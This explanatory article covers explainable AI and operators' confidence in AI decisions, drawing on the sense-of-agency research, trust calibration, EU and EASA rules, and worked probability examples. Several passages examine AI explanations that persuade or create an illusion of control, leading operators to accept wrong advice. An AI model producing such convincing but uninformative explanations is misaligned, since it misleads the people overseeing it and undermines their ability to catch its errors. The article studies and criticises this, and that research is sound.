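# Explainable AI and Operators' Confidence in AI Decisions

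## What explainable AI is and what it promises operators

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research and a set of methods for explaining how or why an AI system reached an output, such as a diagnosis, a credit score or a steering command. Researchers develop these explanations for several purposes, including debugging and legal accountability. They also hope that seeing a system's reasons will make operators more confident in its decisions and more willing to accept the system. Operators are people who supervise, work with or act on the decisions of an automated system, such as pilots, doctors and plant supervisors.

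Suppose an operator is watching an aircraft's planned route on a screen. A second aircraft appears on a crossing path, and the system advises a right turn of 20 degrees without giving a reason. The turn may well be correct, but it may also rest on a faulty altitude reading or lead towards a storm that the operator knows about but is missing from the system's data. The operator can accept the advice without checking it or work the problem out from scratch, in which case the system has saved no work.

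In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) describe a simulator task much like this one. They suggest that operators could regain their sense of agency (the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world) if the system showed how it reaches its decisions and what it intends to do. Operators would then have more confidence in the system's decisions and find the system more acceptable. This is a proposal, and it leaves open whether the added confidence is deserved. If the altitude reading is faulty, a persuasive reason for turning right leaves the operator worse off by increasing their confidence in a bad decision.

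### Why learned systems are opaque

Older automation followed rules that engineers wrote. For example, a rule-based adviser might say that if two aircraft will pass within five nautical miles of each other in the next six minutes, the one that has the other on its right should turn. Anyone who doubts the advice can look up the rule and check the predicted distance against the five miles. An adviser trained on thousands of recorded conflicts has no such rule to look up. Training adjusts its numerical weights, often millions in a neural network, until its outputs fit the examples. Each piece of advice is calculated from all of these weights, so an engineer can inspect every one and still not know why the system recommends turning right rather than left.

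Unlike rule-based systems, learned systems have no rule that a person wrote and another person could read. Pagliari and colleagues instead attribute the difference to determinism, saying that rule-based systems are predictable and learned ones are not. This seems slightly off, because an ordinary trained classifier with fixed weights always returns the same output for the same input. Older automation was not always clear to its users either. Pagliari and colleagues review decades of human-factors research in which operators struggled to follow what an automated system was doing, long before machine learning was involved, though somebody could, in principle, find the rule in those systems.

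Designers accept opaque learned models because they often perform better. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. They place deep neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the readable but less accurate end. Their graph of this trade-off is "notional" and plots no measurements, so it is weak evidence about any particular task.

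### Kinds of explanation

In the broad sense that suits operators, an explanation is information shown with an AI output about the reasons for that output, its certainty or what the system intends to do. Six kinds of explanation recur in the research. The examples all concern the avoiding manoeuvre.

| Kind | What the operator gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input pushed the output one way or the other | Closing speed weighed most in favour of the turn; the wind weighed slightly against it. |
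| Counterfactual | What would have to change for the output to be different | With the other aircraft 1,000 feet higher, the advice would have been to hold course. |
| Similar examples | Comparable cases from the data, with their outcomes | In these three past conflicts with the same geometry, a right turn was the answer. |
| Displayed certainty | The system's estimate that its output is right | Right turn: 85 per cent. |
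| Displayed intention | What the system is about to do, and to what end | Turn right now, pass behind the other aircraft, rejoin the route in four minutes. |
| Reasons in prose | An account in ordinary sentences | The other aircraft is faster and will cross ahead, so passing behind it costs the shortest detour. |

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, treats three kinds of explanation as the most prevalent in decision support and sorts them by the question a user might ask: feature attribution for "why?", counterfactuals for "how to?" (how to get a different output), and similar examples for "what else?".

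Feature attribution needs a little arithmetic. One widely used method, SHAP, divides the output among the inputs so that the shares add up exactly:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for this case, φ₀ is its average output over many cases, and each other φ is the contribution of one input. Suppose the adviser's score for a right turn averages 0.40. In this conflict, the closing speed adds 0.30, the crossing angle adds 0.20 and the wind subtracts 0.05, which gives 0.85. These contributions describe only the model. If the model has learned to rely on an irrelevant input, such as the airline's call sign, a good attribution will show this, but the operator still has to recognise that the input is irrelevant.

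To produce a counterfactual explanation, the method searches for an imaginary case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x but gets a different output. Usually several such cases exist. For example, the advice might have changed if the other aircraft had been higher, slower, or two minutes later. Someone has to choose which of these to show the operator, and an operator who can change altitude but not timing will find the altitude case far more useful than the timing one.

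Displayed certainty and displayed intention fit less neatly under the word "explanation". A certainty figure of 85 per cent gives no reason for the advice, and a plan for the next four minutes describes what the system will do rather than why it gave the advice. Gunning and Aha nevertheless provide good precedent for including both. They report a definition that requires an explainable AI system to explain its rationale, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. An operator with only a minute to spare may well care more about the last two than about the rationale.

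### Readable models and added explanations

A designer can make an AI model's decisions explainable in two ways, which Haag calls by their standard names, "intrinsic" and "post-hoc". The intrinsic approach is to choose a model that people can read as it stands, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree. The post-hoc approach is to train whatever model performs best and explain it afterwards. A typical post-hoc procedure changes the inputs slightly, measures how the output changes, and infers a simpler account from the pattern. It can do this without access to the model's internals. Gunning and Aha also describe work in between, where developers modify a deep network so that it learns features people can name, or train a second network to generate the explanations.

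With a readable model, the explanation is the decision process itself, so an operator who follows the branches of a small decision tree has followed the computation. A tree with four thousand branches is too large to follow in practice. An added explanation is a separate description of the model, and it can be wrong. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Explanations written by a language model need particular care, because the model can generate a sensible paragraph about closing speeds regardless of the arithmetic behind the advice.

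Most of the evidence on trust concerns explanations added to a model. Atf and Lewis (2025) gathered 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* Thirty of them used methods that work on any model, such as SHAP, and another 20 visualised what drives a network's output. Only 25 used models readable by design.

### Confidence, trust, reliance and acceptability

Everyday speech treats these four as roughly the same thing. In experiments they can move separately, and they call for different measurements.

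An operator's confidence in an AI decision is how likely they think it is that this particular decision is right. Researchers usually ask for a rating straight after the decision, for instance from 0 to 100. A major advantage of this measure is that researchers can check whether the ratings are calibrated by comparing them with how often the system was right.

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. It concerns the system more than any single piece of advice. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire at the end of a session, on which participants agree or disagree with statements about whether the system is dependable. Of the studies that Atf and Lewis collected, 60 measured trust through surveys and questionnaires and the other 30 through qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis treat trust as a matter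 of "confidence and predictability", which makes confidence, another of the four concepts, part of trust. This is common in the literature, so it helps to check what question the participants answered.

Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice or leaving a task to it. The simplest measure is the rate of agreement, the share of cases in which the operator's final decision matches the advice. However, this also counts operators who would have made the same decision without the advice. Some experimenters therefore record a decision before showing the advice and count how often operators then change it. Where operators can hand over the whole task, the rate of delegation also measures reliance.

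A high rate of agreement with the system may be good or bad. For example, a system might advise on 100 conflicts, each with two options (turn or hold course), and be right in 80 of them. Operator A follows all the advice, so agreement is 100 per cent and 80 decisions are right. Operator B follows the advice in 75 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 5 of the 20 where it is wrong. B's agreement is only 80 per cent, but B makes 90 correct decisions, 75 by following good advice and 15 by overriding bad advice. Operator A shows overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong. Operator B comes close to appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An explanation that led B to follow all the advice, as A does, would raise agreement by 20 percentage points but reduce the number of correct decisions from 90 to 80.

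Acceptability covers how useful and satisfying operators find a system, and whether they are willing to use it. The best-known measure is a scale that Van der Laan and colleagues published in 1997 for driver-assistance technology. Respondents rate the system on nine pairs of opposites, each scored from −2 to +2. Five pairs, such as useful–useless and effective–superfluous, make up a usefulness score. The other four, such as pleasant–unpleasant and likeable–irritating, make up a satisfaction score. Pagliari and colleagues quote the reason for developing the scale, which is that effort on an "intelligent co-driver" is wasted "if the system is never switched on". They add that operators who do not accept a system may never delegate a task to it.

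The four do not always occur together. An operator may follow advice they do not trust because they have no time to check it. Another may find the system pleasant and useful but think tonight's right turn has only a one-in-three chance of being correct. So a study in which explanations raised satisfaction has not shown that they raised confidence, let alone that they improved decisions.

### From expert systems to the DARPA programme

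People wanted machines to give reasons before machine learning became successful. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that reasons with rules taken from human specialists) for advice on bacterial infections. When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type "why", and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. This was easy to arrange because the program worked by chaining rules together and could print the chain. Gunning and Aha judge that such systems fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a program's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. A doctor who sees which rule a program used may still wonder whether the rule is any good. The systems also proved too brittle for real-world complexity.

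The learned models that replaced rule-based expert systems performed better but had no chain of rules to show users. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, responded with a programme that ran from 2017 to 2021 and did much to give the field its present name and shape. It aimed for end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Trusting appropriately meant knowing when to trust the system and when to doubt it, so more trust across the board would not have met the aim.

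The programme's intended user resembled the operator with the crossing aircraft. Gunning and Aha give two examples: an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and later decides which tasks to delegate to it. Eleven teams developed explainable models and interfaces, while another worked on the psychology of explanation. The user should be able to say why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, and how to correct an error.

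DARPA also insisted on tests with people. Gunning and Aha write that an explanation's effectiveness depends on whether it helps the user, so computing a model's explainability automatically would be convenient but not enough. The plan was to compare people who used a system with full explanations, with partial explanations, or with none, and people who used a conventional system that couldn't explain its decisions. The teams were to measure users' satisfaction, trust, task performance, and mental model, which is their understanding of how the system behaves. Asking users to predict what the system will do next is one way to test that understanding.

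### Who wants an explanation, and what the law requires

Operators are one of several audiences for explanations of an AI system. After a near miss, a passenger may want to know what part the system played in the decision. A developer wants to find the conditions under which the model fails, and can spend a week on it. A regulator has to judge whether the evidence for the system's safety is good enough before any aircraft flies with it. An operator may have only a minute to decide, so an explanation that satisfies a regulator can be useless to them. Pagliari and colleagues observe that the push for explainability has come mainly from ethics and certification, which serve wider society's confidence in algorithms, and that few researchers have asked what information operators need to use and accept these algorithms.

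European law reflects this division. Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act, the general law on AI that entered into force in 2024, concern the people who use a high-risk system. Article 13 requires enough transparency for them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The articles don't prescribe a particular kind of explanation. Neither applies yet, because in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation belongs to the people a decision affects. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page,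 a person significantly harmed by a decision based on an Annex III system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The postponement does not cover this article, so it applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful how much use anyone can make of it before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk start to apply only then.

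For aviation, the regulation of July 2026 obliges EU rule-makers to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that fits the safety context. The agency warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. Its concept paper of March 2024, which is non-binding guidance, separates explainability by audience. It covers "operational explainability", for the people using the system, in the chapter on human factors,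 and explainability for development and for analysis after operations in the chapter on assurance. A further issue of the concept paper, which EASA opened for comment until 12 August 2026, extends the work to advanced automation, where the human may be remote from the operation or absent.

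## Why explanations are expected to restore a sense of control

Four decades of research support EASA's caution about relying on a human "in the loop". People who supervise an automated task tend to miss failures, lose track of what the system is doing and take over badly when it needs help. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and attribute it to falling vigilance, too much trust in the machine, and a loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them).

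Supervisors can watch a task and still fail to catch or correct problems. In a 2018 driving study by Victor and colleagues, which Pagliari and colleagues cite, reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but the drivers still failed to stop the car from hitting an object in its path. The problem has since appeared in software development. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) quotes a description of developers who supervise AI coding agents as "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and therefore struggling to find and fix even simple faults.

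Researchers have described the out-of-the-loop problem better than they have explained it. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues proposed that it is linked to the sense of agency. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian build their theory on this link, citing evidence that people closely monitor the events they control and pay little attention to the rest. An operator who no longer feels like the cause of a flight path may therefore stop attending to it. Explanations are proposed as a way to restore that feeling, which should help bring back the operator's attention if this account is right.

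### How the feeling of control arises

In the theory, the sense of agency develops along a chain of intention, action and effect, as when someone wants light, presses a switch and sees the bulb come on. The sense has two sources.

Researchers call one source of the sense of agency retrospective because it depends on the effect that follows an action. When a person presses a light switch, or even just intends to, the brain's motor system predicts what will follow. If the bulb lights as predicted, the person feels that they lit it. If it lights three seconds late, or a different bulb lights, the feeling weakens because the outcome doesn't match the prediction. Many experiments have found that the sense of agency declines gradually as the delay between action and effect increases.

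The other source, which they call prospective, is how easy it is to choose what to do, and it operates before anything has happened. In a 2010 experiment by Wenke and colleagues, participants pressed keys after a prime, a cue that appeared too briefly for them to notice. When the prime matched the key they went on to press, they reported more control over what followed. Chambon and Haggard later argued that this was because the prime made the choice easier, and that the movement itself played no part in the effect. The two sources also interact. Sidarus and colleagues found in 2013 that a matching prime raised ratings of control only when the key press had an unexpected effect.

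Researchers measure the sense of agency by asking people how much control they felt, or by measuring intentional binding (also called temporal binding), the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* makes a matching distinction between the feeling of agency, a background sense of being in charge that needs no thought, and the judgement of agency, a conclusion about who caused what. A person alone in a room may judge that they caused an unexpected noise, because nobody else could have, even though it didn't feel like their doing.

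### Where automation and opacity break the chain

Automation can damage every link. When a system advises an operator to turn right by 20 degrees, the intention comes from the system, so the operator has little left to choose. In an experiment by Barlas and Obhi, people felt the most agency when they had the most options and the least when they had only one.

The operator also does less, perhaps only clicking "accept". That click is a command to a computer, and *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the outcomes of such commands.

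Automated systems delay the effect of an operator's action and set off chains of reactions that the operator didn't foresee. Opacity is most harmful here, because an operator who can't tell what the system is trying to do can't predict what will happen next, and so has no prediction to compare with the outcome. This account is consistent with a flight-simulator experiment in which participants' sense of agency fell as the level of automation rose.

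Other results fit less well. Wen and colleagues (2015) had people steer a dot across a screen while a program discarded their wrong commands. When a delayed response made the game very hard, players felt more in control with this help than when the computer carried out every command. In a similar experiment by Inoue and colleagues, participants still felt more in control even though they knew that their better performance was due to the assistance. Pagliari and colleagues conclude from the studies of automation levels that the sense of control depends mostly on how much control the operator keeps. The dot game does not fit that conclusion well, because players felt more in control when they had less control. Success seems to produce a sense of control by itself. If so, a reliable system might give its operator that sense without explaining anything.

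### From explanation to acceptance

An explanation could restore the operator's sense of control by supplying the missing prediction. If the screen shows "turn right now, pass behind the other aircraft", the operator expects a right turn, and the outcome matches when the aircraft turns. Because the message comes before the manoeuvre, it may also help the operator decide whether to accept or refuse it. Displaying the system's certainty could help in the same way. If the screen shows 85 per cent for the turn and 15 per cent for holding course, the operator can see how close the decision was and what the alternative would have been.

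Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, had used this reasoning to predict that announcing a system's next action would increase both the operator's control and their acceptance of the system. Pagliari and colleagues turn it into a general model:

explanation → sense of agency → acceptability

The arrows in the diagram mean that explanations make a system more acceptable because they make operators feel more in control, a relationship statisticians call mediation. This is a stronger claim than that explanations raise both agency and acceptability. Pagliari and colleagues only suggest it, so it is a hypothesis. The diagram does not include confidence in the system's decisions. In the text, they list confidence alongside acceptability as something explanations should improve, but do not say whether it comes from the sense of agency or directly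 from the explanation.

Experiments in which sense of control and acceptance rise together don't show that one causes the other. Le Goff and colleagues tested whether acceptance would rise "concomitant with an increase in control and performance". If all three rise, better performance may be causing the other two. People who do well at a task may feel more in control, as in the dot game, and may also like the system that helped them.

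Two equations separate the possibilities. Let X be 1 for operators who get explanations and 0 for those who don't, A their rated sense of agency, and Y the acceptability score:

A = a₀ + aX

Y = y₀ + c′X + bA

The part of the effect that passes through agency is a × b, and c′ is the rest. In an imaginary experiment, explanations raise agency by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and each extra point of agency is associated with an increase of 0.03 points in acceptability on a scale from −2 to +2. The effect through agency is then 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 points. If acceptability rose by 0.5 points in total, the other 0.2 points came from something else, perhaps because operators found the information useful.

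Even a good fit to these equations would leave the second arrow, from sense of agency to acceptability, in doubt. The experimenter randomly assigns explanations but not the sense of agency. Cheerful participants may give high ratings to everything, so the two ratings could correlate without one causing the other. A proper test would therefore keep the explanation the same and change the sense of agency by other means, such as adding a short delay between the operator's click and the aircraft's response, or varying the number of manoeuvres on offer. The hypothesis would gain strong support if acceptability moved with agency under both treatments, and if the benefit of explanations shrank once a delay had cancelled the gain in agency. It would count heavily against the hypothesis if explanations raised acceptability just as much when the sense of agency stayed the same, or if changes in agency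 did not affect acceptability.

### The comparison with human partners

To work out what an explanation should contain, Pagliari and colleagues look at how people act together. They argue that a system that makes its own decision rules and acts with some autonomy is more like a partner than a tool. People also readily treat machines as if they had goals and beliefs, a habit the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance.

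*The sense of agency in joint action* (Loehr, 2022) gives the example of two people moving a heavy couch. Each can feel that they moved their own end, and both can feel that they moved the couch together. Neither has access to the other's intentions or muscle commands, so each must predict what the other will do. People report more shared control when their partner is more predictable. By analogy, a machine that shows what it is about to do becomes a better partner.

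Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020), in *Social Agency as a continuum*, order these experiences of acting with others by how much they raise or lower the sense of agency. In "interfered" agency, at the low end, goals are unclear or the parties barely cooperate, and keeping track of the other party hinders one's own action. In "violated" agency, a subordinate loses the sense of causing their own action. In "vicarious" agency, a leader feels responsible for what a follower did. In "shared" agency, as in the couch case, people act jointly and still know who did what. In "we" agency, at the high end, the distinction between self and other blurs. Pagliari and colleagues add the case of a person acting on a machine's decision. They suggest that an opaque machine puts its operator near the interfered end, and that explanations move the operator towards shared agency.

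Explanations may not restore a sense of control just by making a system transparent. Silver and colleagues treat cooperation as the key dimension, and a system can be transparent without being cooperative. A clear message that the autopilot is saving fuel at the expense of the schedule gives no sense of partnership to an operator who needs to land on time. Silver and colleagues also define social agency in terms of other human beings, and note that "we" agency doesn't seem to arise with a robotic partner.

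Experiments with a simulated partner support part of the analogy. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, asked people to stop a growing circle before it turned red and they lost points. Sometimes they worked alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a program that stepped in on 30 per cent of trials. On trials where they stopped the circle themselves, the 123 participants in the first experiment rated their control at 69 out of 100 when alone and 63 with Bobby. The 102 participants in the second experiment gave ratings of 72 and 62. When Bobby could only watch, ratings hardly changed. The mere possibility that a machine would act therefore reduced people's sense of control over their own successful actions, as expected from interfered agency.

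Temporal binding showed the opposite pattern. Participants reproduced the interval between their action and its effect as slightly shorter with Bobby than alone (0.91 against 0.98 of the true interval in the first experiment), which researchers usually interpret as a stronger sense of agency. The evidence for this difference was weak, and some researchers doubt that binding measures agency, because it also occurs when one event causes another without anyone intending it. Still, anyone testing the model has to say which kind of agency is supposed to make a system acceptable. Rated control seems the better candidate because, like accepting a system, it involves a considered judgement.

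### Three levels of intention

If a machine should reveal its intentions, its designers have to decide which ones. Pagliari and colleagues use a model by the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie that distinguishes three levels. A distal intention sets a goal and starts the planning. A proximal intention fits the plan to the present situation by selecting a particular action. A motor intention guides the movement while it happens. The three levels might look like this on the operator's screen when an aircraft on heading 090 meets crossing traffic near a storm:

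| Level | What the system would display | What the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | Stay five miles from all traffic by the shortest detour, then rejoin the route. | The plan takes no account of the storm. |
| Proximal | Turn right 20 degrees now and pass behind the crossing aircraft. | The new heading leads towards the storm. |
| Motor | A moving arrow shows the aircraft banking and its heading swinging from 090 to 110. | The aircraft has turned too far or too slowly. |

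The motor display lets the operator follow the turn but comes too late to inform the decision to turn. The proximal display lets the operator predict the turn and veto it. Only the distal display shows that the system's goal is incomplete, which will cause trouble again at the next conflict. Pagliari and colleagues would choose the level according to the needs of the situation. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) make a related proposal for AI agents that carry out whole workflows. They suggest letting users decide when to see each of three types of explanation, which cover the agent's actions and process, its uncertainty, and coordination.

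The evidence is thinnest for the distal level, and Pagliari and colleagues call for experiments on whether displaying the most abstract intentions improves the sense of control. Their examples at the motor level come mostly from brain-computer interfaces that read a person's intended movement and pass it to a robot hand, which the person then feels agency over. Because the information in these examples travels from human to machine, the results are little evidence of how a display that informs a human would affect the sense of control.

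It is also unclear what a machine's distal intention would be. Pagliari and colleagues leave open whether machines can form intentions, and grant only that some internal states of machines have some properties of low-level intentions. A route planner contains an explicit goal and a sequence of steps that a screen could show, but a network that has learned to output "turn right" from recorded conflicts may contain neither. If so, an explanation about staying five miles from traffic would describe what the network's designers wanted, and an operator who took it for the network's own plan might expect the network to follow it. The theory is therefore better suited to systems that plan and act than to those that classify and advise.

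### Feeling in control and having control

Bennett, Metatla and colleagues reviewed 30 years of research on human–computer interaction and found that "agency" and "autonomy" can refer to a sense of control, to material independence or to identity. The explanation model concerns the sense of control. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that this sense of control can be illusory, meaning that the operator has no objective control over the task.

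Such illusions are easy to produce. In *Ageing and agency*, participants rated how much control they felt over the movements of an experimenter's arm. The 14 younger adults' ratings averaged 3.36 when a prime matched the movement and 1.39 when it didn't. The effect was smaller in older adults. Brain stimulation can mislead people more directly. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, stimulating certain motor areas in neurosurgical patients can produce movements they identify as their own.

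A display that explains the aircraft's actions by announcing "turn right" just before it turns right is much like the arm experiment. The observer receives a cue, sees a matching movement, and feels involved. The display could therefore increase the operator's sense of control without giving the operator any way to change the turn.

Pagliari and colleagues cautiously defend illusory control as a way to keep operators engaged. They accept that inducing it raises ethical questions, and want these weighed against the benefit of having an operator who still notices errors and can take over in an emergency. Their defence has some force, because if people attend to what they believe they control, even a false belief might keep them watching. But safety depends on whether they then catch the failures, and the drivers with their eyes on the road did not. An operator who falsely believes a control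 works will also reach for it in an emergency and lose time finding out that it doesn't.

Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, take a stricter view, accepting illusory agency only where the stakes are low and only as a supplement to real agency. Their examples are the buttons at pedestrian crossings and the close-door buttons in lifts. The stakes in supervising aircraft are much too high to qualify. They also point out that self-reports measure only perceived agency, so high ratings of control can't show that an explanation gave users any real control.

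Persuasion poses a similar problem. In research on recommendation systems, explanations have increased users' trust and satisfaction and made the recommended items more persuasive. Pagliari and colleagues warn that explanation can come close to manipulation, and that explanations should not be "convincing-looking information" that leads operators to accept proposals without discussion. Their model provides no way to detect such explanations, because its two outcomes are the sense of agency and acceptability, and a convincing but uninformative explanation could raise both.

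Pagliari and colleagues refer to the principle of "meaningful human control", which the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out in 2018 as two conditions that an autonomous system can meet without a person operating it directly. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to a human being who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

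This makes the dot game look less like an illusion, because the players wanted the dot to reach its target and the program discarded only the commands that worked against that aim. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, argues from such experiments that people's sense of agency depends on how well a system's behaviour matches their intentions, which is close to what the tracking condition requires. Tiebosch also cites Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rule that a system should act on a person's immediate reason unless it conflicts with one of that person's more distant reasons, such as a long-term goal. If the operator turns left by mistake, into the path of the other aircraft, an autopilot that ignores the command still serves the operator's wish to avoid a collision, so on this view the operator remains in control.

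The rule works only if the system's model of the operator's goals is correct. The operator may be turning left on purpose to avoid a storm that the system has no data on, with enough room to clear the traffic. An autopilot that ignores this command in the same way has taken control away. Tiebosch discusses a similar case from construction machinery, in which operators' sense of agency fell sharply when the machine steered towards a goal instead of helping with the path. Tiebosch suggests that the operators may have had a different and equally valid idea of the goal. That supports a link between agency and tracking, but the link is too loose for ratings of control to prove control, since the participants who felt they were moving the experimenter's arm had no influence on it in either the philosophical or the mechanical sense.

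A more direct test would change the operator's reasons and see whether the system's behaviour changes too. If the operator marks the storm on the map and the proposed route bends around it, the system is tracking that reason. If the route stays the same and the operator only gets a clearer explanation of the right turn, they have learned something but gained no control. The explanation can still help them decide when to intervene, provided they have a working override and time to use it.

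Explanations can help more with the tracing condition, which depends on understanding. But Zafari (2022), in *Agency in Sociotechnical Systems*, cites an argument by Boos and colleagues that users can answer for a process only if they can understand, predict and influence it. A good display of reasons and intentions can let operators understand and predict the process, but the rest of the design has to give them influence over it. Without that influence, an operator who feels in control may accept the blame for a turn they had no power to stop.

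## When an explanation is a good reason for more confidence

An operator who reads that the aircraft will turn right to pass behind crossing traffic may well feel more in control and more confident about the turn. Whether the operator should be more confident depends on how often the system's turns are correct and whether the explanation would have been different if this turn were wrong.

### Calibrated and warranted trust

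Researchers have long held that people should trust an automated system exactly as much as it deserves. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace the idea to work on industrial automation, including a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness, which is its ability to do what the operator depends on it to do. Operators who trust a system beyond its ability misuse it, and those who trust it too little leave a useful tool unused. Likewise, when an operator rates turns as 80 per cent likely to be right, about 80 per cent of them should be right.

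An operator's trust can look correct on average even when they trust the system at the wrong moments, so *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), like DARPA, emphasises users' ability to recognise when to rely on a system.

Trust is an operator's attitude toward a system, and trustworthiness is a property of the system, so either can change without the other. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that engineers can build a reliable system but cannot program people's trust in it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they notice.

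*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) adds the condition that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company builds an excellent model and gives it a handsome interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface is right only by luck, and would still trust it if the model got worse. The paper proposes measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The more trust changes with the model, the more of it is warranted. Researchers could test explanations the same way. If operators trust a deliberately damaged model as much as a sound one when both give fluent explanations, the explanations are creating trust that doesn't depend on the model's quality, as the interface did.

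On this account, an explanation warrants trust when users understand the model's actual reasoning and find that it matches their own idea of sound reasoning. Even a short decision tree gives no such reason for trust to someone who doesn't know what sound reasoning about aircraft separation looks like. That person can still rely on test results or a long record of good advice.

The philosophers Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi apply a stricter standard. *The Meaning of "Explainability Fosters Trust in AI"* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises their argument that trusting a system means relying on it without monitoring it, and that today's explanations rarely give doctors good reason to monitor a medical AI system less. Similarly, an explanation might give an operator supervising a vehicle good reason to be more confident in one right turn, but not to look away from the screen.

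Many studies assume that explanations should increase trust, which is known as the explainability-trust hypothesis. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) argues that this is only half of their purpose, since explanations can also expose wrong predictions. An explanation therefore also succeeds when it rightly lowers trust, and Jacovi and colleagues count distrust of an untrustworthy system among the goals of XAI. They imagine a model that is right only half the time and an explanation that shows which cases it tends to get right. For example, if a credit model were right for 90 per cent of applicants with long credit histories and 10 per cent of an equal number with short ones, a lender who knew this could follow it for the first group, do the opposite for the second, and be right 90 per cent of the time.

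### The explanation as evidence

Probability theory makes this more exact. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 per cent of conflicts, and the operator knows it. The odds that a given piece of advice is right are then 4 to 1. Seeing an explanation should change them as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(explanation | advice right) ÷ P(explanation | advice wrong)

The last two terms form the likelihood ratio, which compares how often this explanation appears with right advice and with wrong advice. If it is equally likely with both, the ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 80 per cent, however clear and satisfying the explanation is. If it is three times as likely with right advice as with wrong advice, the odds rise to 12 to 1 and confidence to 12/13, or about 92 per cent.

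A ratio of 3 has consequences for the cases where that explanation does not appear. Imagine that the operator finds the explanation convincing in 60 per cent of the cases where the advice is right and in 20 per cent of those where it is wrong. Over 100 conflicts:

| Explanation | Advice right | Advice wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 48 | 4 | 92% |
| Unconvincing | 32 | 16 | 67% |
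| All | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Confidence should rise to 92 per cent in 52 cases and fall to 67 per cent in the other 48, which leaves the average at 80. Explanations therefore cannot be a good reason for more confidence in every case if operators already know how accurate the system is. If their average confidence rises, the explanations have made them overconfident. Operators who initially underestimate the system are an exception, although telling them its accuracy would correct that more directly.

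Even when the explanation is unconvincing, the advice is right two times out of three, so an operator whose own judgement is no more accurate than that should still follow it. If there are two options and the operator has no other information, overriding the advice is the better bet only when the explanation is more than four times as likely to accompany wrong advice as right advice.

### From confidence to correct decisions

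Whether better evidence leads to better decisions depends on what operators do with it. Let a be the rate at which they accept right advice and b the rate at which they accept wrong advice. With two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing correctly, so the accuracy of operator and system together is:

accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − b)

With a = 0.80 and b = 0.60, this gives 0.64 + 0.08 = 72 per cent. If explanations make operators more willing to accept all advice, so that both rates rise by 0.10, accuracy rises to 78 per cent. The operators are no better at telling right advice from wrong, and they would reach 80 per cent by accepting all of it. If explanations instead help them tell right advice from wrong, with a = 0.90 and b = 0.30, accuracy reaches 86 per cent, which is higher than the system achieves alone.

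The benefit of accepting more advice depends entirely on the system's being right more often than not:

| Acceptance rates | AI right in 80% | AI right in 50% | AI right in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.80, b = 0.60 | 72% | 60% | 56% |
| a = 0.90, b = 0.70 | 78% | 60% | 54% |
| a = 0.90, b = 0.30 | 86% | 80% | 78% |

If the system is right with probability p, and an explanation raises the rates at which operators accept its correct and incorrect answers by the same amount d, their accuracy changes by (2p − 1)d. The change is zero when p is one half and negative when p is lower, so a persuasive explanation does the most harm in the unusual cases where the system is weakest.

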